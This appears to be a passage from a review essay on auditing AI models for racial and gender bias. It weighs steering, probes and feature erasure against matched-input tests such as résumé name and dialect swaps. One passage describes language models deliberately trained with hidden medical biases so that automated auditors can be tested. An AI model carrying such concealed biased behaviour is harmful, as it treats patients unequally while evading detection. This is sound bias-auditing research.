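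The size of the gap also depends on which names are tested. The gap of 4.26 points in Llama-3.1-8B comes from names given almost exclusively to girls or to boys. When Cyberey and colleagues also included names for which up to 10% of the babies were of the other sex, the gap fell to 1.26 points. With all but the most evenly shared names included, it was 0.54. So for most applicants, the name would make much less difference than the steering score might suggest. The first drop is steep enough that the almost exclusively female or male names may also differ from the others in some other respect, such as how rare they are or which ethnic groups use them.

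One might object that steering disturbs the model's whole assessment of the applicant, so that the output changes for reasons unrelated to gender. Cyberey and colleagues checked this by measuring how much each of the other facts in the application contributed to the variation in ratings. They used the first-order Sobol' index, which is the share of the output's variance that one variable explains by itself:

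index for variable x = variance of the average output at each value of x ÷ total variance of the output

In Llama-3.1-8B, credit history had an index of 0.33 with no mention of gender and 0.34 under steering. Across the four models and the five most influential variables in each, steering changed no index by more than 0.01, while the explicit swap changed indices by up to 0.02 and adding a name changed them by up to 0.07. By this measure, steering interfered with the rest of the application less than adding a name did.

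The check is reassuring about the variables on the list, but it can miss an effect that is the same for every applicant. Suppose the gender direction also contained some formality, which raised every applicant's rating by the same amount. Steering would then shift all the ratings together without changing any variable's share of the variance, and the auditor would attribute the whole shift to gender.

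Cyberey and colleagues included tasks on college admissions and medical questions partly to check whether steering raises false alarms, and most of the gaps and scores there were below one point. Steering can also detect less than an input test. When they stated applicants' race in the admissions task, Qwen2.5-7B's acceptance rate changed by 3.18 points, but steering along two different race directions gave scores of only 0.88 and 0.14, so an auditor who relied on steering alone would have missed most of the effect.

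### Two race directions, two answers

Cyberey and colleagues gave Saul-7B, a model trained on legal documents, a hypothetical criminal case in which the only evidence was something the defendant had said, and asked it to convict or acquit. Switching the defendant's words from White Mainstream English to African American Language raised the conviction rate by 2.91 points. Steering the model along the race direction, which they had computed from the same kinds of dialect text, gave a score of 19.66, the largest in the paper.

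They then computed a second race direction from texts that people had written both as themselves and in the voice of someone of another race, and the score was 4.62. With both directions, the model appears to convict more often as its representation of the speaker becomes more Black, but the first score is over four times the second. If a regulator tolerated scores of up to 5 points, Saul-7B would fail with the first direction and pass with the second.

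Cyberey and colleagues think this probably happened because the two directions came from different layers and had different scales. That is plausible, but an auditor has to choose a layer and a scale, and no independent measurement shows which choice is right. The score of 19.66 is therefore a reason to investigate Saul-7B, but it should not be read as the size of the model's racial bias. The sign of the effect is better supported than its size.

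The other three models gave steadier results across the two directions. Steering gave 6.61 and 6.39 for Ministral-8B, 3.21 and 2.69 for Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.25 and 1.75 for Qwen2.5-7B. Saul-7B may therefore be unusual, but it also gave the most alarming result, and an auditor who used only one direction could not tell that the result was fragile.

Input tests had a worse problem with the same task, because their results depended on how race was indicated. When Cyberey and colleagues stated the speaker's race instead of changing the dialect, Saul-7B convicted Black speakers 14.70 points less often than White ones, and the other three models did so by 6 to 15 points. An auditor who tried only the explicit statement would conclude that the models strongly favoured Black defendants, even though the dialect swap alone would suggest that race hardly mattered.

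This supports the argument that no single swap can stand in for race. But it complicates the claim that output tests miss the dependence, because stating race explicitly revealed a large one. Steering gave the opposite sign in all four models, so it evidently did not reproduce the effect of telling a model that a speaker is Black. Perhaps steering measures how the models respond to implied race, while the explicit swap measures how they respond to stated race. If so, a thorough audit needs both methods.

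### Equal approval rates

In the credit and conviction tests, at least one change to the input also altered the decisions. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) makes a stronger claim for internal audits, using mortgages. It argues that they can find a dependence on race even where a good input test finds none.

The researchers wrote 1,500 matched pairs of loan applications. Each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, county and loan-to-value ratio, but one application had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name. The researchers gave the applications to Gemma-3-12B, a Google model trained to follow instructions, and allowed it to answer only with one letter for approval or another for denial.

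The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. It treated the two applicants differently in only 22 of the 1,500 pairs, approving only the White-name applicant in 12 and only the Black-name applicant in 10. This difference was not statistically significant. The model's confidence was also about the same for both groups. These results are excellent by the usual standards of an input-output audit.

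At each layer, Tripathy and Buckmann then subtracted the activation for the White-name application from the activation for its Black-name partner and averaged the result over all the pairs. The length of this average difference grew from nearly 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. They interpret this as a racial signal that the model amplifies and then suppresses before it answers.

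The activations also grew between layers 24 and 46, and the difference seems to have grown roughly in proportion to them. It was about 1% of the size of a typical activation both at layer 24, where it was just starting to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaked.

Tripathy and Buckmann tested whether the difference could affect decisions by adding multiples of it to the activations for 100 of the pairs. The model had originally approved 32 of the applicants with White names. When they steered these towards the Black average in layers 18 to 24, using the largest multiple, nearly all the approvals became denials. Few of the denied applicants with Black names were approved when steered towards the White average.

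The effect of steering depends on its direction. Tripathy and Buckmann also steered the approved applicants with Black names towards the White average, an equally large push in the opposite direction, and few of those approvals became denials. If the model simply denied applications whenever someone disturbed its activations badly enough, this push would have had the same effect.

A placebo test used pairs in which both names were typically White or both were typically Black. If any change of name produced the same effect, race would not be the explanation. The average differences within a race were much smaller than those between races, and adding them flipped far fewer approvals. This is good evidence that the model represents something that distinguishes the two groups of names. It is weaker evidence about steering, because the same multiple of a smaller difference is a smaller intervention.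 A placebo difference scaled to the same length as the racial one would be a better comparison.

Gemma's later layers did not respond to steering, so Tripathy and Buckmann took the differences from those layers and added them at layer 24 instead. Adding ten times the difference from layer 46 flipped every approval. They conclude that the later layers still contain information relevant to the decision, rather than accumulated noise. But the difference at layer 46 is much longer than the one at layer 24, so adding ten times the layer 46 difference may be a stronger intervention than adding forty times the layer 24 difference.

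The multiples are large. Two matched applications differ, on average, by one times the difference, and the largest multiple was forty. If the difference is about 1% of the size of an activation, the largest change was about 40% of that size. It is disputed whether a change this large shows that the model uses race in ordinary decisions, and the approval rates suggest that it does not in this task.

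This objection weakens the argument for looking inside the model but does not refute it. A model with equal approval rates may have no representation of race that could affect a mortgage decision, or it may have one that does not affect its decisions with this particular prompt. The bank might want to know which is true, because it may later rewrite the prompt or add information to the applications. It would have to repeat an input-output audit after every such change, whereas an internal audit might show in advance that a change could make the model unfair.

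The results for other models make such a warning harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-14B also approved the two groups at similar rates and had growing internal differences, but steering mainly flipped decisions for applicants with *Black* names, and it worked in later layers. An auditor therefore can't assume that the vulnerable group or the relevant layers will be the same in the next model. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering produced no reliable flips. At the layers where steering had an effect, the model gave less than half of its probability to the two permitted answers, which means its output had broken down. This shows that the method can be inconclusive, so the lack of reliable flips isn't evidence that Llama-3.1-8B is safe.

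### Internal scores for competence and hiring

Steering along a direction for race is not the only option. An auditor can also measure something that ought to matter to the decision, such as how competent the model takes an applicant to be, and check whether race or gender shifts it. Fuentes and Mueller did this with their direction for expertise. Their score is the position of an activation along that direction:

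E = h · (e ÷ length of e)

Here h is the activation at the last token of the user's message, and e is the expertise direction. The dataset consists of 2,000 work-related questions from 20 occupations, with an added sentence in which the user mentions a detail such as gender, race, income level or job.

The score was higher, as it should be, when the user's job was relevant to the question, and higher for adults than for children. A measure that failed these checks would not be worth using to look for bias.

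The evidence that race and gender affect the score is much weaker than the paper's main text suggests. Fuentes and Mueller write there that the models represent users of different races and genders as differently competent, even though the reading level of the answers hardly changes. But in the caption to the figure that presents these scores, they report no significant differences by gender or race. The shifts mentioned at the start of the report may therefore be noise. Fuentes and Mueller do describe significant differences within particular occupations, but with 20 occupations, several groups and three models, some comparisons would probably look significant by chance.

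The hiring experiment has the same problem. The main text treats it as a case where internal signals differ between groups but hiring rates do not. In the appendix, however, Fuentes and Mueller report no significant differences between groups in either hiring rates or expertise scores. For Gemma-2-9B, the average scores of Black women, Black men, White women and White men were all between 67.01 and 67.28.

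Stated income affected the reading level of the answers, but an output test can detect that. Steering along the expertise direction changed hiring decisions, but the paper lacks good evidence that race or gender moves applicants along that direction. An auditor would need to show both links, from race or gender to the direction and from the direction to the decision, to establish a hidden bias.

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) connect the applicant's group to the decision more directly by using explicit labels. They gave models pairs of candidates and asked them to choose "1" or "2". To examine the models' internals, they started with two candidates who were both labeled male, White and not disabled. They then changed one of the first candidate's labels, such as from White to Black, and recorded how the activation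 at the last token changed.

Most of that change may have nothing to do with hiring, so they measured only the part that pointed towards the answer "1" and away from "2". A positive number means the label pushed the model towards choosing the first candidate. They averaged this number over 1,770 pairs of candidates, once for a model trained only to predict text and once for the same model after developers had also trained it to follow instructions and human preferences. The difference between the two averages shows how the additional training changed the label's effect.

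In the early layers of Olmo-3-32B, the training made almost no difference. By the last layer, it had shifted the effect of being female by +0.267, the effect of being Black by +0.440 and the effect of being disabled by −0.083. The signs match the models' choices, since the same kind of training increased the advantages of female and Black candidates and the penalty for disabled ones. The sizes match less well, because across ten pairs of models the training increased the female advantage in the choices somewhat more than the Black advantage, whereas the internal shift in Olmo-3-32B was larger for race than for gender. Averaged over all layers, the shift for disability was slightly positive, at +0.049, but still the lowest of the three.

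The models' choices already showed these effects, so the internal measurements do not reveal a hidden bias. At the last layer, measuring how far an activation points towards "1" is almost the same as reading the model's answer. The measurements are still useful because they indicate where in the model the effect develops and help connect it to a stage of training. A developer who wants to fix the problem needs to know this, but an applicant or a regulator may not.

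### Does inside access help an auditor find a bias?

In all of these studies, the researchers did not know in advance how much the model depended on race or gender, so they could not check whether the internal method had given the right answer. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, avoided this problem by training versions of Llama-3.1-8B to answer medical questions with one of three biases they had chosen: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, or recommending low doses for Asian patients.

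Another language model then acted as the auditor. It saw ten of the biased answers, could send the medical model further questions, and had 15 turns to describe the bias. A third model scored the description from 1 to 5. In some runs, the auditor could also use two turns on an internal tool. One tool steered the medical model towards honesty, another translated its activations at different layers into words, and the third listed its active features and described what they represented.

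Wang and colleagues audited 163 of these models, three times each. All three tools helped the auditor identify the racial bias. In one model with this bias, for example, the translation tool produced words such as "minimal" and "minimizing" alongside words related to being Asian, which pointed to both the trigger and its effect on treatment. For the age bias, however, honesty steering lowered the auditor's scores by 0.21 points.

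This is a fairer test than comparing an internal method with a single swap, because the auditor could always question the model and read its reasoning. Without internal tools, the auditor did best on models whose written reasoning openly mentioned the biased factor. The results suggest that the tools do not reliably make up the difference when the reasoning leaves that factor out. Race was the bias that the auditor identified most successfully, and the only one for which every tool helped. Age was the hardest to identify, and one of the tools made the auditor's results worse, perhaps because it took up turns that the auditor could have used for questions.

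## The case that encoded information need not be used

Suppose an auditor trains a probe on a hiring model's activations, and the probe identifies Black applicants 95% of the time. The hiring model still may not take race into account, because the probe is a separate model that can rely on information the hiring model doesn't use.

### How auditors train and score a probe

To train a probe, the auditor runs a few thousand résumés through the model, stores an activation for each, and labels it with the applicant's race. A linear probe, the most common kind, gives each number in the activation a weight and adds up the results:

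score = w · h + b

Here h is the activation. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until high scores go mostly to Black applicants, while the hiring model stays the same. The auditor then tests the probe on new résumés. If 80% of the applicants are White, a probe that always predicts "White" is right 80% of the time, so accuracy means little without that baseline. Many researchers instead report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen Black applicant scores higher than a randomly chosen applicant of another race. The AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

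A probe can also be a small neural network, but a powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also assigned every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and trained the same kinds of probes to predict these tags. ELMo can't have learned the random tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which word has which tag. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity.

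| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large network could have got most of its score by memorising words. An auditor of a hiring model could run a similar check by assigning each first name to a random group. If the probe learns the random groups almost as well as the real ones, it may only have memorised names.

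Low selectivity suggests that a probe learned the task itself, but does not prove it. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that had looked highly selective by other measures still reached 74% on random tags. This result raises doubt about whether success on a control task always comes from the probe alone.

Researchers have since adapted control tasks to newer models and subtler confounds. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to predict when copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run would succeed. Success depended partly on the activation's position in the reasoning, so the researchers also trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. A probe that had learned only the position would do equally well on both sets of labels.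 All 50 probes did better than their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. An auditor who worries that a race probe is detecting formality could likewise shuffle the race labels among equally formal résumés.

### Information that the task never needed

A probe can pass all these checks and still detect information that the model doesn't use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the decision. A probe nevertheless read tense from one network's activations with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing would get 50%. The figure was 82.9% for the same network trained on an equal amount of data with mixed tenses.

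Much of this information came from the numbers representing individual words, which the networks had inherited from earlier training on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started with random numbers instead, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, still above chance. They also trained networks on artificial strings of letters into which they had inserted the letter "c" at random, so that its presence was unrelated to the answer. The networks encoded its presence anyway, and larger networks encoded it more strongly.

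A language model that screens résumés learned about race in earlier training, so we should expect its activations to contain information about race whether or not it uses that information in hiring. A probe that finds the information is therefore only weak evidence that the model uses it.

### Removing a property to see whether it matters

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Amnesic Probing* to remove a property from a model's activations and check whether the model gets worse at its task. They tested BERT, an early Google language model, which correctly predicted about 94% of words in this set-up. For each property, they erased the directions that linear probes had used to read it, and as a control they erased the same number of random directions.

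| Property | Probe accuracy | Words predicted after erasing the property | Words predicted after erasing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine categories | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, broad categories | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
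| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probe did worst on grammatical relations, yet erasing them did the most damage. It did fairly well on phrase boundaries, and erasing those did no damage. Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and importance to the output, but six properties are too few to establish that, and the number of erased directions ranged from 22 to 738, which makes the damage hard to compare. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, because a probe could read them and the rest of the model didn't need them. Even this result depends on the task. When BERT had to predict masked words, erasing the ends of phrases lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, slightly more than erasing random directions did.

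The erasure method was also crude. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for grammatical relations and both versions of part of speech. With the original method, erasing random directions did more damage than erasing the property in two of the three cases. With a more precise method, erasing grammatical relations lowered word-prediction accuracy only to 79.5%, while erasing random directions left it at 94.0%. BERT seems to use grammatical relations, but far less than the original figures suggested.

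Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not retest phrase boundaries. But a method that removes too much should make unused properties look important, so excess removal can't explain why erasing phrase boundaries did no harm.

Work on newer models has moved from whole properties to individual features. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few candidate features from a large dictionary. They told Google's Gemma-2-9B to answer wrongly when asked whether statements were true, and examined a linear probe that predicts from the model's activations whether a statement is true. They ranked 16,384 features first by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights, and then by how much small changes to each affected Gemma's answer. The top 100 on the two lists shared only 12 features,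 though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

Tiwari and colleagues ranked features in two lists, one for the probe and one for their effect on the answer. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers. Removing the same number that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The comparison is partly circular, because the features on the second list were selected for their effect on the answer. On statements not used for the rankings, the gap between the first two groups narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%.

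They also selected features from the probe in a way that accounted for how active each feature was. Removing 16 of those changed 17.6% of the answers, more than removing the features from both lists. So probes can find information that a model uses, but an auditor can't tell what the model uses from a probe's weights alone.

Probe accuracy can also fail to show *where* a model uses encoded information. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on Chameleon-7B had close to maximum accuracy at every layer, but intervening had its largest effect at layer 5.

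### Race in chest X-rays

The clearest dispute over whether encoding implies use is in medical imaging. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, showed that neural networks can recognise a patient's race from chest X-rays, which expert radiologists cannot do. They also took a network trained to detect disease, kept its weights fixed and trained a new final layer, in effect a probe, to predict race. The probe worked even where race and disease were poorly correlated, and they concluded that diagnostic networks risk using race.

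In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) argued that the probe cannot support this conclusion. They ran the same test on several networks with X-rays from the CheXpert data set. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each racial group from the other two.

| Network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
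| Trained to detect disease in all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease in White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

A network trained only on everyday photographs can't have learned to use race to diagnose disease, yet the probe predicted race as well from that network's features as from those of the diagnostic networks. General features such as edges and textures may be enough to predict race once someone trains a new layer on them.

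A network's diagnosis can be unaffected by race even if it uses the same features that a probe uses to predict race. Suppose the network computes two numbers for each patient. Healthy Black patients get (2, 0), healthy White patients (0, 2), sick Black patients (4, 2) and sick White patients (2, 4). The sum of the two numbers is 2 for every healthy patient and 6 for every sick one. The first number minus the second is 2 for every Black patient and −2 for every White one. A diagnosis based on the sum would not depend on race, although a probe could predict race perfectly from the difference.

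As a further test, Glocker and colleagues resampled the test patients so that the racial groups had similar ages and rates of disease. On the original test set, the network wrongly answered "no finding" for 23% of the Black patients and 20% of the White patients who should have had a different label. After resampling, both figures were 20%, so the difference probably came from the mix of patients. A gap remained for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), where the network detected 72% of cases in Black patients and 78% in White patients.

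Glocker and colleagues also looked at the main directions along which the activations varied, to see whether any direction that separated sick from healthy patients also separated the racial groups. They saw no obvious overlap, but statistical tests found that scores for pleural effusion differed between Black and White patients. They concluded only that they had no strong evidence that the network used race. This kind of inspection can also raise concern, as when *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* found larger differences between racial groups, and between the sexes, in a general-purpose X-ray network than in one trained on CheXpert.

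The best evidence on the other side comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained networks with many different settings on X-rays from Boston, measured how well a probe could read demographic attributes from each, and compared this with the gap in error rates between groups. For "no finding", the correlation was 0.82 for age and 0.81 for sex and race combined. It was 0.71 for race in detecting effusion and 0.59 for sex in detecting a collapsed lung. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes this kind of correlation as a test for whether a network relies on a sensitive attribute.

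Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a network may encode an attribute without using it. Encoding and the gap could be correlated because some training settings increase both. They also found that training methods designed to remove demographic shortcuts narrowed the gaps with little loss of accuracy. This is closer to evidence of use, but these methods retrain the whole network and may change much besides its treatment of race.

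In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the same activations to measure both encoding and dependence, with six pre-trained networks and 230,697 X-rays. They trained linear classifiers to detect ten findings, such as pneumonia. They then removed from the activations everything about an attribute that a linear formula could predict, retrained the classifiers and recorded how far the AUROC fell.

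| Attribute | AUROC of the probe | Average fall in AUROC for the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The probe identified heart failure less accurately than race, but removing heart failure did about twelve times as much damage. The strength of the attribute's association with the finding explained about half of the variation in dependence.

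Removing race also left unequal performance almost unchanged. The AUROC for the findings differed between racial groups by 0.071 before the removal and 0.070 after it. The race information that the probe detected apparently did not explain the unequal results, though an auditor who found both might assume that it did.

Kim and colleagues' measure can still miss discrimination. They retrained the classifiers after removing race, so the new classifiers could make up for the loss with other features that correlate with race. The measure also detects only uses of race that make the classifier more accurate. If a classifier lowered Black patients' scores because of a false stereotype, removing race might not reduce its accuracy. Counting how many diagnoses changed would be a better test for an auditor.

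Glocker and colleagues are right that a race probe can't show whether a diagnostic network uses race, since the probe succeeds even on a network that has never processed an X-ray. It is less clear whether diagnostic networks do use race. Yang and colleagues trained whole networks to diagnose disease, while Kim and colleagues added classifiers to fixed ones, so both sets of results could be correct.

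### What a "race" feature stands for

A probe trained on racial labels may detect another characteristic that differs between the groups. In CheXpert, Black patients were on average five to eight years younger than White and Asian patients, so a probe could predict race better than chance by estimating age. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart at different hospitals, but their predictions of race were less accurate and transferred poorly. The experiments suggested that the networks were predicting race through other characteristics that differed between the racial groups.

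In language models, the meaning of a race feature depends on the texts used to find it. Hu and colleagues trained separate probes on clinical notes that stated a patient's race and on notes that only hinted at it, for example by mentioning an interpreter. For Black patients, the directions found from explicit notes were close to words such as "African" and "black", while those found from hints were close to the names of places such as Haiti and the Caribbean. For White patients, the directions found from hints were close to "Russia" and "Moscow", because Russian was the most common language mentioned for White patients in the data. An auditor who labelled that direction "White" and steered along it would partly be testing how the model treats Russians.

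Sparse autoencoders might help by separating such associations into different features. Northeastern University's *New research decodes hidden bias in health care LLMs* describes a study in which Hiba Ahsan and Byron Wallace applied one to Gemma-2 as it processed hospital notes. They found features that linked Black patients with stigmatising concepts such as incarceration, gunshots and cocaine use. An active feature shows only that the information is present, so Ahsan goes too far in saying that an active race feature indicates that race is informing the output. The associations still suggest what might go wrong if the model did use the feature.

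Hu and colleagues went further and changed the models' internals. Each neuron in a model adds a fixed list of numbers to the activation, and they selected the neurons whose lists pointed along a probe's race direction. They then asked three models to infer patients' race from notes that only hinted at it. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. For the patients each model misclassified, Hu and colleagues forced the neurons associated with the wrong answer to push against that answer.

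Intervening on neurons found from explicit mentions of race eliminated the original wrong answer in all three models. At the mildest setting, Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly every time, Llama about 80% of the time and Mistral-7B 75%. Intervening on neurons found from hints left some of the original errors in place. At the strongest setting, Qwen answered "unknown" in 63% of cases, a sign that the intervention had disrupted the model more generally.

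The prompt explicitly asked for the patient's race, so this is evidence that the neurons affect how a model names a patient's race, but not that race affects treatment. One would expect suppressing neurons that favour the word "Asian" to stop a model from answering "Asian".

The errors that remained are a problem for sceptics too. Hu and colleagues suggest that other parts of the network compensate when someone suppresses neurons linked to indirect cues. So if an auditor suppresses a few neurons linked to race in a hiring model and its decisions stay the same, the model may still be using race through other neurons.

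### When a failed probe can clear a model

Defenders of probes can accept all of this and still argue that encoding is necessary for use, because a model can't act on an internal estimate of race it doesn't have. Glocker and colleagues compare the probe to a medical test that never misses a case but raises an unknown number of false alarms. A negative result would clear the model, and a positive one would be a reason to test further. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for studying language models, researchers commonly use probes this way, to shortlist parts of a model for later interventions.

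A negative probe result is evidence that the model doesn't use race only if the probe would have found race had the activations encoded it. Suppose the activations are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for Black applicants and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for White applicants, with each group split equally between its two pairs. Both groups average (0, 0), so subtracting the averages gives no direction, and no linear probe can fully separate the groups. Multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for every Black applicant and −1 for every White applicant, and later layers of the model could compute something similar.

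Kim and colleagues' networks contained information of this kind. After they removed the linear signal, a small neural network could still predict sex from the activations with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with an AUROC of 0.91. This makes it hard for auditors to choose a probe. Hewitt and Liang's results support using simple probes, which are less able to memorise, but simple probes are more likely to miss information encoded in a complicated way.

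A probe can also fail because the auditor trained it on the wrong texts or looked in the wrong place. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a network that counts objects in images. They copied an object's activation from an image of two objects into an image of that object alone. In the middle layers, this changed the network's answer from one to two, even though probes predicted the count poorly from those activations. In the final layers, probes on the objects' activations were more than 90% accurate, but copying the activations no longer changed the answer. An auditor who intervened only where the probe did best would have concluded that the objects' activations had no effect on the count.

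## The case for testing inputs and outputs

An employer's model affects applicants through its decisions. If it rejects a résumé that mentions Howard University but accepts the same résumé with Georgetown in its place, the applicant has lost an interview because of that line, whatever a probe detects in the activations. On this view, an auditor should change such cues and record the model's decisions rather than examine its activations.

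Testing inputs and outputs avoids the problem that a model may encode an attribute without using it, because a changed decision is evidence of use. It needs no access to the activations, and it tests everything the employer runs, including the prompt. The inputs are résumés that a real person might submit, whereas steering can push activations to values that no résumé would produce. Cyberey and colleagues, who used steering, also used first names to check their results.

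### From employers to language models

The method comes from economics. Researchers can't tell from hiring records alone whether employers discriminate, because employers see things about applicants that researchers don't. In some earlier studies, researchers sent pairs of people to job interviews, but no two people are perfectly matched, and these people knew what the study was about. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) instead sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago.

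Bertrand and Mullainathan randomly gave half of their fictitious résumés names such as Emily Walsh and the other half names such as Lakisha Washington. To choose the names, they looked for large racial differences in Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in Chicago what race they associated with each name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively African American in the records but not to many of the people they asked. Résumés with White names got about one callback for every 10 sent, and those with African American names about one for every 15.

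Bertrand and Mullainathan decided against signalling race through membership of a minority organisation because they felt that affiliations "may especially convey more than race". The Howard line has this problem, and names may have it too, since they can suggest social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this by looking up how educated the mothers of children with each name were, and found little relationship between the mothers' education and callbacks.

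Auditors can make a tighter comparison with a language model than with an employer. An employer would notice the same résumé under two names, but a model has no memory of earlier requests unless someone supplies it, so an auditor can submit both résumés in a matched pair. Testing many pairs is also inexpensive. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used 24,024 pairs of fictitious Black and White candidates for real job postings.

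Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 pairs. In 60 of them only the Georgetown version gets an interview, in 40 only the Howard version does, and in the rest both versions get the same answer.

gap = (60 − 40) ÷ 1,000 = 2 percentage points

If the college made no difference, the 100 pairs with different answers should split about evenly, like 100 coin tosses. A split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the auditor should test more pairs before drawing a conclusion.

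The 100 differing answers do not by themselves show bias, because models often answer the same prompt differently when rerun. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a study in which a clinical model changed its action in 8.7% of repeated runs, and in 17.9% for decisions about controlled drugs. Auditors therefore need to measure how often answers change when the same prompt is repeated. These random changes inflate the share of pairs with different answers, but they tend to cancel out in the gap.

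Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations on descriptions of patients in pain that either stated race and sex or implied them through a name. None of 1,386 comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 69 would have looked significant by chance. The result is strong for pain ratings, where they could rule out differences of more than one point on a ten-point scale, but weaker for opioids, where one of their two studies could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

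The result also depends on which decision the auditor records, such as hiring or pay. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found that older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were 14% more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men, but that most of the models recommended paying women less.

### Dialect as a covert cue

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) used dialect, a cue developers were less likely to have anticipated than names. It adapted the matched guise technique from sociolinguistics, in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in different dialects.

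Hofmann and colleagues compared a model's responses to paired texts in African American English and Standard American English. One text might begin "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its partner "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". They put each text into a prompt that did not mention race, such as "A person who says … tends to be", and compared the probabilities the model assigned to next words like "lazy" or "intelligent".

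The study tested 12 versions of older models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly about African Americans, its top associations included "intelligent" and "ambitious". For speakers of African American English, they included "suspicious" and "aggressive". The models also matched these speakers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials like those that Cyberey and colleagues ran, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the defendant's words were in African American English and 62.1% when they were in Standard American English. When the prompt described the defendant as guilty of first-degree murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for Standard American English.

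Newer models still show the effect. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with both names and dialect. All 19 were more likely to call a person hireable if the person had a Black name rather than a White one, by an average of 3.1 percentage points, but less likely if the person wrote in African American English, by an average of 30.5 points. An auditor who tested only names would have concluded that the models slightly favoured Black applicants.

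Törnberg suggests that developers overcorrected the bias that was easiest to see. That would explain the pattern, but the experiment did not test how the models came to behave this way. The dialect result for hiring also rests on only 15 pairs of short introductions, so it is better evidence that many models share the bias than of how much the bias would affect real applicants.

The format of the test also affects how much bias it finds. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three models to rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gap between dialects was generally larger when a model saw both dialect versions of a tweet together than when it rated them separately. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by 52%. If an employer uses a model to rank applicants against each other,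 an auditor who submits résumés one at a time may underestimate the bias.

### Searching for factors that nobody listed

Writing matched pairs by hand is slow, and the auditor still has to guess which cues matter. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) calls matched résumé audits the gold standard for causal claims about discrimination, but says they are too expensive to repeat every time a company retrains its model.

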